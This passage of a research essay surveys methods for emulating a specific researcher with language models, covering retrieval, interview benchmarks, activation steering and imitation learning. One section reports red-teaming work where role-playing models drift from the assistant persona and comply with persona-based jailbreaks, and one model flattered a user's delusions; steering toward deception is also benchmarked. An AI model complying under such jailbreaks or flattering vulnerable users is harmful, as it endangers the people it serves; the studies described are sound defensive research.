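The author's own specification did best, so some of its value was specific to the person. The random pairing still gave nearly half the gain. Gulaya attributes much of that to scores near the bottom of the scale, where almost any engaged answer is an improvement, and the rest to coincidence. For example, the model had to predict how the conquistador Hernán Cortés responded to an offer of physical help. Given the specification of Bernal Díaz, who wrote the account, it predicted that Cortés would refuse because accepting would look weak to his followers. Given the specification of Sunity Devee, an Indian maharani, it predicted that he would refuse out of spiritual discipline. The two predictions scored 4.8 and 4.6, respectively.

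An emulated researcher that reaches Alice's decision for somebody else's reasons would be harder to excuse, because those reasons would lead it to a different decision from hers at the next step.

The −0.25 partly reflects whether the model could tell that it had the wrong specification, because refusals score 1. Gulaya had removed names from the specifications, but in 587 answers written with the wrong one, mostly from the random pairing, the model pointed out the mismatch 60.6 percent of the time. When it received a sixteenth-century conquistador's specification for Seacole, it identified the period and declined to predict. In a test on Alice, Ben's notes would have to be similar enough in subject and period for the emulation to use them without objecting.

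### Ten facts from the same pool

In the comparisons so far, the model received a whole text or a fixed summary. Gulaya also tested retrieval with five memory systems, which store facts about a person and find the relevant ones when a model needs them. Four were commercial (Mem0, Letta, Supermemory and Zep), and the fifth was a simple one from Base Layer. All five received the same pool of facts about each author, and each retrieved up to ten per question.

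Giving the model selected facts can work better than giving it all of them. It averaged about 2.61 across the authors with facts chosen by Supermemory, the best of the five, and about 2.36 with all the facts at once. Irrelevant facts probably distract the model or make it more likely to conclude that the answer isn't there.

The systems rarely selected the same facts as relevant, though. Gulaya compared every pair of systems on all 546 questions, and in 35.9 percent of these comparisons the two systems' lists had no fact in common. Among the four commercial systems alone, the figure was 40.4 percent. On average, only 8.3 percent of the distinct facts in two lists appeared in both. When Gulaya counted facts on loosely the same topic as matches, the overlap was still only 19.1 percent.

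Many different facts may support the same prediction, so four of the five systems weren't necessarily wrong. But if two teams built emulations of Alice from the same notes with different search software, the emulations could be using almost entirely different passages at step 200. Before trusting a decision based on retrieved text, it would be worth repeating it with another retrieval system.

Adding the specification to the retrieved facts raised scores by about 0.2 points for Letta and Zep and by 0.12 for Mem0. It made almost no difference on average for Supermemory, where 57 questions gained a point or more and 53 lost a point or more.

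Many of the losses Gulaya examined were on questions whose answers retrieval had already found. One question was how Yung Wing, a Chinese-American educator, explained technical ideas to people outside the field. In the book, he simply lists the machines a workshop would need. With retrieved facts alone, the model predicted a practical explanation and scored 4.2. With the specification added, it described him as an indispensable mediator who reframed things strategically, and the score fell to 1.8. Gulaya documents this harm through individual cases and doesn't measure how common it is.

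In a research run, a summary of Alice's habits could do similar damage when the question is simply which dataset she used.

### Selecting from a thousand people's interviews

For *InterviewSim*, Li and colleagues collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 living or recent public figures, about 11.5 hours per person, and broke the transcripts into questions and answers. They used the oldest 80 percent of each person's interviews as source material and the newest 20 percent as the test. Splitting interviews by date is closer to an emulated researcher's situation than splitting a book, because the model has to predict later statements from earlier ones.

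The main comparison covered 100 people, each with more than 1,000 past answers, and 30,355 test questions. GPT-4.1 answered as each person. Three other models rated from 1 to 5 how closely the content of its answers matched the person's real answers, and judged whether its answers contradicted facts from the person's interviews.

| Material | Content, GPT-4o as judge | Content, Claude | Content, Gemini | Contradictions, Claude |
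|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 3.27 | 2.21 | 2.60 | 19.9% |
| Long extract from Wikipedia | 3.39 | 2.19 | 2.67 | 18.6% |
| 100 past answers in date order | 3.24 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 16.2% |
| 1,000 past answers in date order | 3.34 | 2.62 | 2.86 | 12.4% |
| 100 retrieved answers | 3.52 | 2.61 | 2.94 | 14.9% |
| 50 retrieved and 50 recent answers | 3.54 | 2.58 | 2.97 | 14.3% |

On content, 100 retrieved answers matched or beat 1,000 answers in date order and took up about 10,000 tokens instead of 90,000, but the larger set led to fewer contradictions. A likely reason is that an answer often touches on facts the question didn't mention, which a search based on the question won't have fetched. A research emulation would run into this constantly, so it makes sense to keep a general record of the person in the context window alongside the retrieved passages.

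The Wikipedia extract, written about the person rather than by them, hardly helped according to two of the three judges.

Li and colleagues also replaced the 100 retrieved answers with 100 random ones from the same person, to separate the effect of relevance from the effect of reading the person's words. The content score, judged by GPT-4o, was 3.27 with only the person's name, 3.38 with the random answers and 3.52 with the relevant ones. Ten relevant answers scored 3.46, higher than the 100 random ones.

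To assess personality, the judge rated each set of answers for five broad traits and compared the result with a profile from the person's real answers. Agreement was 71 percent with only the person's name, 76 percent with random answers and 78.4 percent with relevant ones. Random answers gave about two thirds of the total gain in personality agreement but less than half of the gain in content. Any sample of someone's speech seems to convey much of their manner, but predicting what they would say depends more on finding the right passage.

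The most useful result for a research run comes from sorting the test questions by their similarity to questions the person had already been asked. The table shows how much 100 retrieved answers improved the content score over the name alone.

| Test questions | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar quarter | +0.15 | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Second quarter | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.20 |
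| Third quarter | +0.21 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| Most similar quarter | +0.45 | +0.67 | +0.65 |

The gain on the newest questions was between about a fifth and a third of the gain on the most familiar ones. Public figures often tell the same story to many interviewers, so retrieval can do very well on familiar questions by finding an earlier telling. The gain on new questions is encouraging but small. Over a long run, an emulation should move further from anything in its corpus, so retrieval would help less just as drift becomes more likely. No one has measured this in a research run.

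The differences are small, and the judges are imperfect. Human annotators, who could also call a tie, agreed with the model's ranking only 45.6 percent of the time when two answers were one point apart, and 93.6 percent of the time when they were three points apart. The averages cover tens of thousands of questions, so random errors should mostly cancel, but a bias shared by the judges would not. Li and colleagues also didn't test the simulations with another person's answers, so part of the gain may come from the topic rather than the speaker.

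### Friends who try to spot the real person

Judges who know the person can notice things that a scoring model can't. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested an emulation of its lead author on his friends, who had known him for an average of 6.45 years. In the test, called the Personal Imitation Game, a friend chats for up to ten minutes with two anonymous partners, one of whom is supposed to be the author, and then chooses which one it is. The topics were invented emergencies, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

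The emulation ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. It drew on 434,085 private messages from 2013 to 2024, split into 500-token chunks. For each reply, the software used the current state of the game as a search query and inserted the 50 closest chunks, which took up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens. The prompt also included a personality test, a profile of the author's writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

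Judges chose the emulation over another friend who was pretending to be the author in seven of ten games. When the emulation competed against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. People weren't clearly better at the game when all the players were human. In an earlier study with groups of three acquaintances, they picked the right person in 17 of 30 games.

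The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The emulation exaggerated the author's style, with too many emojis and one greeting repeated three times in the same format. It opened a conversation with a favourite phrase that he usually saves for the end. It rarely drew on facts about his life, even when the messages contained them. In one game the author mentioned New Orleans, and the friend recognised him because they had been to a bachelor party there. The emulation had access to the same exchange but didn't use the reference. Another friend called the players incompetent and became suspicious when one of them didn't push back, because the author would have.

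Retrieved chat may encourage this kind of exaggeration. Fifty chunks chosen for their similarity can contain the same mannerism many times, even if the author used it only once a day. They also contain a lot of other people's writing, because he sent only 38.9 percent of the messages in the archive. But the prompt also included an instruction to stay on topic and an explicit description of the author's style, and either could explain some of the failures. Wellyanto and colleagues didn't test a version without retrieval, so we can't tell from the games what retrieval contributed.

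The game also rewards sounding like the person, and two partners can discuss an elephant for ten minutes without making a decision that distinguishes them. Alice's colleagues would be better judges if they could ask what she would do with a failed experiment.

Retrieval may be poorly suited to reproducing style. Wellyanto and colleagues report that a similar study, the Individual Turing Test, found fine-tuning better for everyday chat style and retrieval better for personal opinions. Li and colleagues saw a similar division when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on each person's interviews. Compared with putting 100 past answers in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the personality score from 74.8 to 77.8 percent but lowered the content score from 2.73 to 2.44. Their prompt used answers in date order, so retrieved answers might have widened the gap in content.

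### Choosing a scientist's next paper

Sci-Twin, introduced in *MirrorMind*, is the test closest to research judgment. It was built from the publications of 200 scientists and has 16 questions about each. Half ask whether the scientist has worked on a given concept, and half ask which of ten papers the scientist wrote next. Every system received 30 to 60 of the scientist's earlier publications, and two language models answered the questions.

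| Memory system | Next paper, Qwen3-14B | Next paper, GPT-4o-mini | Worked on the concept, Qwen3-14B | Worked on the concept, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 42.1% | 62.4% | 59.4% |
| mem0 | 38.3% | 41.7% | 61.5% | 67.1% |
| HippoRAG | 41.1% | 47.5% | 69.5% | 66.1% |
| MemoryOS | 46.8% | 46.1% | 69.3% | 66.9% |
| MirrorMind | 49.3% | 52.4% | 72.0% | 68.7% |

MirrorMind improved the choice of the next paper by 10 to 12 percentage points, while mem0, another memory system, made almost no difference to that task. MirrorMind combines retrieved passages with summaries of career periods and a map of the scientist's main concepts, and the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three.

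The next-paper task mainly measures topic choice, although its makers describe it as a test of style and of how a scientist thinks. The question already includes the scientist's recent papers, and someone who has just published three papers on a protein will probably publish a fourth. Funding and co-authors also influence what comes next. A system could do well on this test and still be unable to predict whether Alice would drop an explanation after two patches, since she would publish on addition networks either way.

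### When a passage supplies judgment

Retrieval can make an emulation more faithful when the corpus shows the person dealing with the same kind of problem and the search finds that passage. Otherwise, the retrieved text still provides real quotations and a more accurate tone, which make the emulation sound more like the person but don't improve its decisions.

The experiment that copies Alice's emulation at step 200 and gives one copy her notes and another Ben's could distinguish these cases if it also gave a further copy random passages by Alice. If the random passages worked as well as relevant ones, retrieval would be adding little more than her manner.

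The contents of the index matter as much as the search. Working notes, reviews of other people's papers and emails about failed experiments are more likely to record decisions than finished papers are. The index should also exclude the emulation's own output. By step 200 the emulation will have written far more about this problem than Alice ever has, so a search would usually return the emulation's own pages. It would then treat its five patches as her opinion.

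The software could also insert nothing when even the best match is weak, and mark the step as one for Alice herself. This would catch questions her corpus doesn't cover, but not the paper on patching neurons, which had the highest similarity in the example.

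## Steering the model's activations toward a persona

Activation steering changes the model's activations, so it takes up no space in the context window and works however long the run has been. Repeated descriptions and retrieved passages add text, which can lose influence as the window fills. But steering requires access to the activations, which in practice means using a model with public weights or getting help from the company that runs it.

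### From examples to a direction

At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of several thousand activations, which can be treated as a vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used the standard recipe for finding a persona direction in these vectors:

1. Instruct the model to show a trait, such as scepticism, and have it answer a set of questions.
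2. Have it answer questions again under instructions not to show the trait.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers in each set.
4. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

The result is a vector *v*, often called a persona vector or steering vector. To apply it, software adds a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at that layer whenever the model computes a token:

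h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait.

The same recipe works with a real person's writing. *SteerX* (2025) pairs each text the person has written with a language model's neutral response to the same prompt. It subtracts the neutral text's activations from those of the person's text and averages the differences across pairs. Both texts in a pair cover the same subject, so most of the content should cancel and leave the person's manner. For Alice, each pair could be her notes on an experiment and the default assistant's notes on the same experiment.

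Suppose a layer's activation had only two numbers. Two sceptical answers have average activations of (3, 6) and (5, 4), so the mean with the trait is (4, 5). Two credulous answers have average activations of (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the mean without it is (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An activation's *projection* is its position along this direction, calculated as 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

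| | Before steering | Constant steering, α = 2 | Capping, floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step with little scepticism | (2, 1), projection 2 | (3.2, 2.6), projection 4 | (3.2, 2.6), projection 4 |
| A step with plenty of it | (5, 5), projection 7 | (6.2, 6.6), projection 9 | (5, 5), projection 7 |

*Constant steering* adds the same push everywhere, so it makes an already sceptical step more sceptical still. *Capping* intervenes only when the projection leaves a set range. With a floor τ and a direction of length 1, the rule is:

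h' = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

If the projection is already above τ, the activation stays the same. A similar rule can impose a ceiling. Capping seems better suited to a long run, in which some steps have drifted and others haven't.

### The Assistant Axis

The most thorough study of capping, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), tried to stabilise the default assistant. The researchers worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and had each model answer 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model filtered out answers that didn't play the role, and the team averaged the activations of the rest into role vectors.

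They then looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as tricksters, bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's mean activation minus the mean of all the fully played roles, which gave nearly the same direction.

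Part of this axis seems to exist before chat training. Applying it to models that had not had chat training made them more likely to complete "My job is to" by describing the work of a therapist or consultant.

To find out when models leave the assistant's end of the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested models stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy and philosophy, whichever of three models played the user.

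What the user says also affects this drift, so length alone doesn't explain it. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Bounded tasks, technical questions and editing kept models near the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

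The further a model had drifted from the assistant while playing a role, the more often it complied with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. The kind of role also mattered. Models playing demons complied more often than models playing angels, although both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues then capped activations in Qwen and Llama. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data, roughly the ordinary assistant's average. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped eight adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. They tested the models on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, that told the model to adopt a persona likely to help with something harmful.

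Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and the floor by their results on these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well capping works. They also replayed individual conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had originally told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but the capped model hedged.

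None of the three models was a frontier model even at the time, and none used step-by-step reasoning. The result is still good evidence that capping can hold a model to its default character.

### Holding Alice instead of the assistant

An emulation has to hold a character other than the assistant, so a floor on activations along the Assistant Axis would pull Alice's emulation in the wrong direction. When Lu and colleagues capped Qwen's activations along this axis during a jailbreak that cast it as a dealer in insider information, Qwen still accepted the role but steered the user toward lawful alternatives, as the assistant would.

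A ceiling on the axis would keep the emulation from sliding into the assistant, but it might replace one wrong character with another, because moving away from the assistant doesn't lead to any particular person. When Qwen was steered away from the assistant, it answered as an economist born in São Paulo, with a made-up biography. It began to sound like a mystic when steered further.

Alice's profession makes the axis even less useful. Researchers, analysts and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, so her emulation could turn into the assistant while hardly moving along the axis. A research run also consists largely of technical questions, the kind that kept models near that end in Lu and colleagues' measurements. This suggests that the work itself would pull the emulation toward the assistant, though the models they measured had no assigned persona.

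Keeping the model in Alice's persona would require a direction specific to her, such as the model's activations as Alice minus its activations as the assistant on the same research problems. It would also require a minimum value along that direction, set from pages Alice wrote. No published study appears to have capped activations along a named person's direction over a long run and then compared the emulation's answers with that person's.

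Even for the default assistant, restoring the activations' projection onto Lu and colleagues' axis may not restore the behaviour. *ContextEcho* includes a small test on Qwen 3 32B after part of a real coding session had shifted the model's answers away from the assistant's usual manner. The researchers pushed the activations back along the axis at three strengths. The projection recovered smoothly as the strength rose, but the judged score fell by 0.24 points on the scale of 0 to 3.

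The test covered only one layer, halfway through the model, whereas Lu and colleagues had capped eight later ones. Nobody checked whether the steering had made the model less fluent, which could also have lowered the score. Capping may still work, but the failed test shows that the projection can't prove a character has returned.

### Einstein by prompt and by vector

The closest test of steering toward an individual comes from *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, including impersonations of the famous scientists Albert Einstein, Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking. Bas and Novak built a direction for each behaviour from ten contrasting prompts and 20 questions, then used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. The prompted version just told the model who to be. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each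 answer showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates and vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked as well as prompting for general dispositions but far worse for individuals. Bas and Novak argue that this is because a vector can change how a model's replies sound but can't supply facts that haven't come up in the context, such as Curie's discovery of radium. Style and format cues, their fifth category, gave mixed results.

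Steering also made the answers worse. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80. These averages cover all trials, and quality fell steadily as steering got stronger, so a carefully chosen strength would probably do less damage. Bas and Novak describe fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it.

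The comparison demands more of steering than an emulation would. Alice's emulation would have her description in the context window and use steering as a supplement, so the vector wouldn't have to supply the facts. The model tested was also small. On the other hand, the judge scored resemblance to Einstein, and Bas and Novak warn that such a judge may reward caricature. Even prompting's score of 89.1 doesn't measure whether Einstein would have given those answers.

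A model may already have dispositions that an emulated researcher needs, such as care and persistence. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b toward 53 traits. The nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already strong and had little room to rise. Maximum steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points out of 100, respectively. A vector for "careful researcher" would therefore do little to distinguish Alice from the default assistant.

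Alice is distinguished by a combination of less common traits, and these can interfere with one another. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward two general traits at once, testing 171 pairs. In some pairs, each trait came out much weaker than it had alone, but only when the model showed neither trait by default. Using separate vectors for Alice's dryness and her impatience with exceptions could therefore weaken both traits.

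### Directions from one author's texts

A direction computed from Alice's own writing would avoid having to list her traits. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, 2026) built such directions for individual writers of Reddit posts, tweets and longer pieces. They had a small model rewrite a sample of each writer's text with one aspect of style reversed, for example by making figurative language literal. The difference between the activations on the original and on the rewrite gave a direction for that aspect.

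Tran and colleagues found that the directions for one author's tone, structure, syntax and other aspects shared a large component. When they removed it, the two directions in 60 percent of pairs partly opposed each other. A plain average therefore keeps the shared component and cancels some of the rest. On a development set of Reddit posts, a single direction built without separating the aspects scored 0.055 for similarity to the author's style. Averaging the directions for four aspects scored 0.442, and merging them with a method that preserves more of the conflicting parts scored 0.485.

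The merged direction's advantage over the single one was much smaller in some of the main tests. With Qwen3-4B on Reddit posts, the merged direction scored 0.678 and the single one 0.655. The gap was larger with a Llama model, where the scores were 0.676 and 0.552.

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) describes GLASS, a method that changes the steering vector with the context. It keeps one global vector for a writer's stable habits and a bank of local vectors for habits that depend on the situation. For each new text, the software retrieves the local vectors that fit. This works like retrieving passages, except that the software inserts activations instead of text.

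These methods aim at style. Tran and colleagues gave the model a finished text whose meaning it had to keep, so their tests didn't involve the author's judgment. At step 200, such a vector could restore Alice's habit of numbering her objections, but she would still object to the wrong things.

### Simulated students who doubt too much

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tested steering a language model to behave like an ordinary chatbot user, rather than the assistant, in multi-turn conversations. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the two sets of average activations. They then added the resulting direction to Qwen 3.5 9B's activations while it played a confused student with a maths tutor.

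A judge compared each simulated conversation with a real student's and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. With only a basic instruction in the prompt, steering raised the rating from 2.61 to 2.73. The whole gain came from writing style, and the rating for how the student approached the problem didn't change. Prompting worked much better than steering, and the unsteered model scored 3.50 with step-by-step reasoning, a profile of the particular student and the real message length in the prompt.

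An emulation always has a profile, so the results for steering combined with a profile matter more. When the profile described the student's writing style, the strongest steering lowered the rating from 3.49 to 3.20. When it described how the student interacts, the weakest steering raised the rating slightly, from 3.19 to 3.24, but the strongest lowered it to 2.97. In a separate comparison, the strongest steering most often gave the least distinct expression of the student's individual features, because it pushed the model toward being a user in general.

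Strong steering also exaggerated some student behaviors. Real students expressed doubt in 33.7 percent of their messages, the unsteered model in 39.4 percent and the strongly steered model in 57.2 percent. Strong steering raised the rate of mistakes from 12.7 to 24.7 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for real students. But it made the rate of misunderstandings more realistic, raising it from 3.6 to 18.9 percent, close to the real students' 21.5 percent.

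Another experiment by Jeong and colleagues is closer to Alice's decision at step 200. They gave the model 735 real conversations and asked after each turn whether the user would now give up. Without steering, the model predicted that the user would leave early in 48 percent of conversations, and at the strongest setting it did so in 67 percent. But steering hardly improved the timing. The model picked the exact turn in 4.4 percent of conversations without steering, 5.9 percent at the best strength, and 4.4 percent at the strongest.

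Similarly, a vector might make Alice's emulation more likely to drop explanations in general without making it drop them at the second patch. It would then drop some explanations that she would have kept.

The direction may be more useful for monitoring than for steering. Without any steering, simulated students whose activations lay further toward the user role were rated more realistic, with a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after adjusting for message length. In another set of conversations, the projection fell over successive turns. A falling projection on Alice's direction could therefore signal that another anchor is needed. But the correlation was much weaker for how students interacted, at about 0.2, so this signal too would mostly reflect style.

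### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that steering vectors are generally not *identifiable*, meaning that at least one other direction would have produced the same behaviour. So even if steering with a vector makes the emulation sound like Alice, we can't conclude that the vector represents her.

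Suppose a model's later layers depend on the first of two activations but not the second. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the vectors point in very different directions, so nobody could tell from the output which one was added.

The proof applies the same idea to a real model. For a small push, the output changes by approximately αJv, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each activation. If some nonzero vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. This requires that such a v₀ exists and that the push is small enough for the approximation to hold.

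Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two small models. Adding random directions at right angles to each steering vector typically changed trait scores by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. In another test, two standard methods of extracting a direction for sentiment produced vectors that pointed partly in opposite directions, yet the scores differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. One test found larger differences for truthfulness and agreeableness, about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

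Steering may still work, but success on a behavioural test doesn't show which direction in the model corresponds to the trait, if any single one does.

A more practical worry for emulations is that two candidate vectors for Alice could reproduce her manner equally well but lead to different decisions about the sixth patch. The random directions left the trait scores almost unchanged, but they did change the model's output. In Qwen, adding a random direction to the formality vector shifted the model's scores for the next token almost as much as the formality vector itself had, and the steered texts were equally formal but different. Choosing between Alice's vectors would therefore require her answers to held-out questions, because a style test would rate both the same.

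### What a fixed vector can carry

The results above and survey data suggest a more general reason to doubt that a single vector can keep an emulation faithful to one person. Nobody has tested this inference directly.

1. A fixed vector carries what is common to a person across questions. Suppose the activations behind Alice's answer to question *i* differ from the default by p + qᵢ, where *p* is the same for every question and qᵢ is particular to this one. If the qᵢ point in many different directions, averaging over many questions cancels most of them and leaves *p*.
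2. Most of what is stable and individual about people is specific to questions. In Twin-2K-500, the person-by-item signal was 54.8 percentage points of the variation and the person signal only 6.4.
3. A fixed vector therefore misses most of what distinguishes Alice from other people.

The argument's weak point is the step from activations, in the first premise, to answers, in the second. Many layers of computation lie between them, and the same push can have different effects on different questions. Even in Venkatesh and Kurapath's approximation, the effect, αJv, varies with the prompt because J does. For example, a single push toward scepticism could lower the emulation's rating of "This result is probably right" and raise its rating of "Run the experiment again".

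In the survey figures, those two changes would count mostly as person-by-item signal because they go in opposite directions. So one general disposition may produce many answers that look specific, and a fixed vector may be able to carry a much larger share of Alice than 6.4 out of 61.2.

Some evidence supports this objection. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single steering vector reproduced both a behaviour that models had learned through fine-tuning and their ability to describe it. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that one vector can have quite different effects in different situations. They steered Qwen 2.5-7B in games about sharing money, and a vector for altruism raised its average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100 when the other player had no say.

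In several games, steering along a direction for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but act less so. When a partner had previously betrayed its trust, the strongly steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30, whereas the unsteered model was more likely to express sympathy and invest.

So one vector can produce behaviour specific to the question. But an emulation must behave like the right person, and here even the general trait was the opposite of what it should have been. Similarly, in Jeong and colleagues' work, steering changed how often the model predicted that users would give up but barely improved its predictions of when.

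An experiment could settle the matter with people who have answered many questions twice. For each person, researchers would compute one vector from half the questions, by subtracting the activations for typical answers from those for the person's own. They would then steer a model that has no persona text and have it answer the other half. The measure would be how much person-by-item signal the model recovers, compared with three alternatives:

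- another person's vector, as the wrong-person control
- the same answers supplied as text
- a separate vector for each kind of question

The argument would be wrong if the single vector recovered about as much as the text or the separate vectors, and the other person's vector recovered almost nothing. It would hold if the single vector recovered only the person signal while the alternatives did better. If nothing recovered much, the model was simply too weak to test the argument.

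For a researcher, the questions would have to be about decisions from real projects, including when to give up on an explanation. Without such evidence, the two-patch rule belongs in the text, where the number can be stated exactly. If an emulation also uses steering, the steering should be weak enough not to override that text.

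## What corrections from the original person can guarantee

Alice's two-patch rule belongs in the persona text. If she has never written it down, only she can supply it, and she does so at a *checkpoint consultation* during the run.

The mathematics of consulting an expert comes from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's decisions. The experiments below use games, simulated robots and an invented travel agent, not an emulated researcher, but they share the problem of step 200, where the imitator has reached a situation with no example to copy.

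### How small errors compound

Suppose an imitator learns only from records of an expert's past behaviour. In the situations the expert encountered, it picks a wrong action with probability ε. It then acts alone for T steps, each of which can cost at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from this bound:

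imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

With T = 100 steps and an error rate ε of 1 percent, the bound T²ε is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. It is informative only when the error rate is below 1/T, which for a 200-step run means fewer than one error in 200 steps.

T appears twice because the imitator can make a mistake at any of T steps, and one mistake can affect up to T steps. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. An imitator that always gets the first of 100 decisions wrong, but would get the other 99 right in the situations the expert faced, has an average error rate of 1 percent. If the first mistake leads to situations the expert never faced, the imitator may get all 100 decisions wrong.

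A milder case is a series of yes-or-no answers in which each depends on the one before. A slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for sequence prediction that fits this case. At a slip rate of 1 percent, it gives about 29 wrong answers in 100 steps and 76 in 200. If mistakes didn't carry over, there would be one wrong answer in 100 steps and two in 200.

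The bound improves if the imitator has error rate ε in the situations that its *own* actions lead to:

imitator's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1.

Suppose Alice took over right after her emulation blamed the wrong neurons at step 60. If she could undo the damage and u were 5, the bound for 100 steps would be 5. If the emulation had overwritten the only copy of the network, she might never recover, and u could be as large as T, which would make the bound T²ε again.

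The contrast between 100 and 1 makes the second bound look slightly better than it is, because ε is the error rate in the expert's usual situations in the first bound and in whatever situations the imitator gets itself into in the second, where 1 percent is harder to reach. Also, if the only cost is disagreeing with the expert at each step, u is never more than 1, even when a mistake does damage that nobody could repair. A run could then write a flawed page and still score well by doing at every later step what Alice would do with that page in front of her, although she would never have written it.

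### Labels for situations the expert avoids

To get a low error rate in its own situations, the imitator has to train on them. Ross and colleagues' method, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task. Software records each situation and the expert's action, and trains a first imitator on these pairs.
2. The imitator performs the task, so the new situations include the results of its own mistakes. In some versions the expert still takes a share of the actions in early rounds.
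3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Software adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the developers keep the imitator that does best in validation.

In one test, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. Imitators that learned only from the person's driving didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and it never fell off after 15.

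In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Imitators trained only on its recorded play often got stuck against obstacles, a position the planner never got into. DAgger's early imitators got stuck too, but the planner then supplied the right action for that position, and later imitators learned to get free.

Alice's notes have the same kind of gap. They contain no decision about a sixth patch, because she gives up after the second. Searching a larger collection wouldn't help, since every project in it would have ended or changed direction before it looked like the emulation's project at step 200. If someone shows her the emulation's page and asks what she would do, her answer covers a situation that her own work would never have produced.

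The benefit depends on how much the imitator's earlier output affects its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also tested handwriting recognition, in which the program used its guess at one letter as part of the input for the next. DAgger raised character accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 percent, partly because the previous guess was a small part of the input. An emulation at step 200 depends far more on its earlier output, which fills much of its context window.

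DAgger has the expert label every situation the imitator visits. The kart experiment collected about 1,000 labelled situations in each of 20 rounds. Over 20 rounds of a 200-step research run, Alice would have to judge 4,000 steps, so an emulation needs a way to choose which steps to ask her about.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

DAgger also relies on starting the task again for each round. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do without restarts. Their imitator has a single run, starts out knowing nothing about the particular person, and may ask that person for a decision at any step:

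1. The imitator has a list of possible models of the person. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation. Each also has a starting weight, called its *prior*, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the person makes a decision, software multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that decision, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The updated weights are the *posterior*. Decisions that the imitator made itself don't count.
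3. Software ranks the models by weight and makes a shortlist. A model is on it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The developers choose α in advance, and a smaller α gives a longer list and a more cautious imitator.
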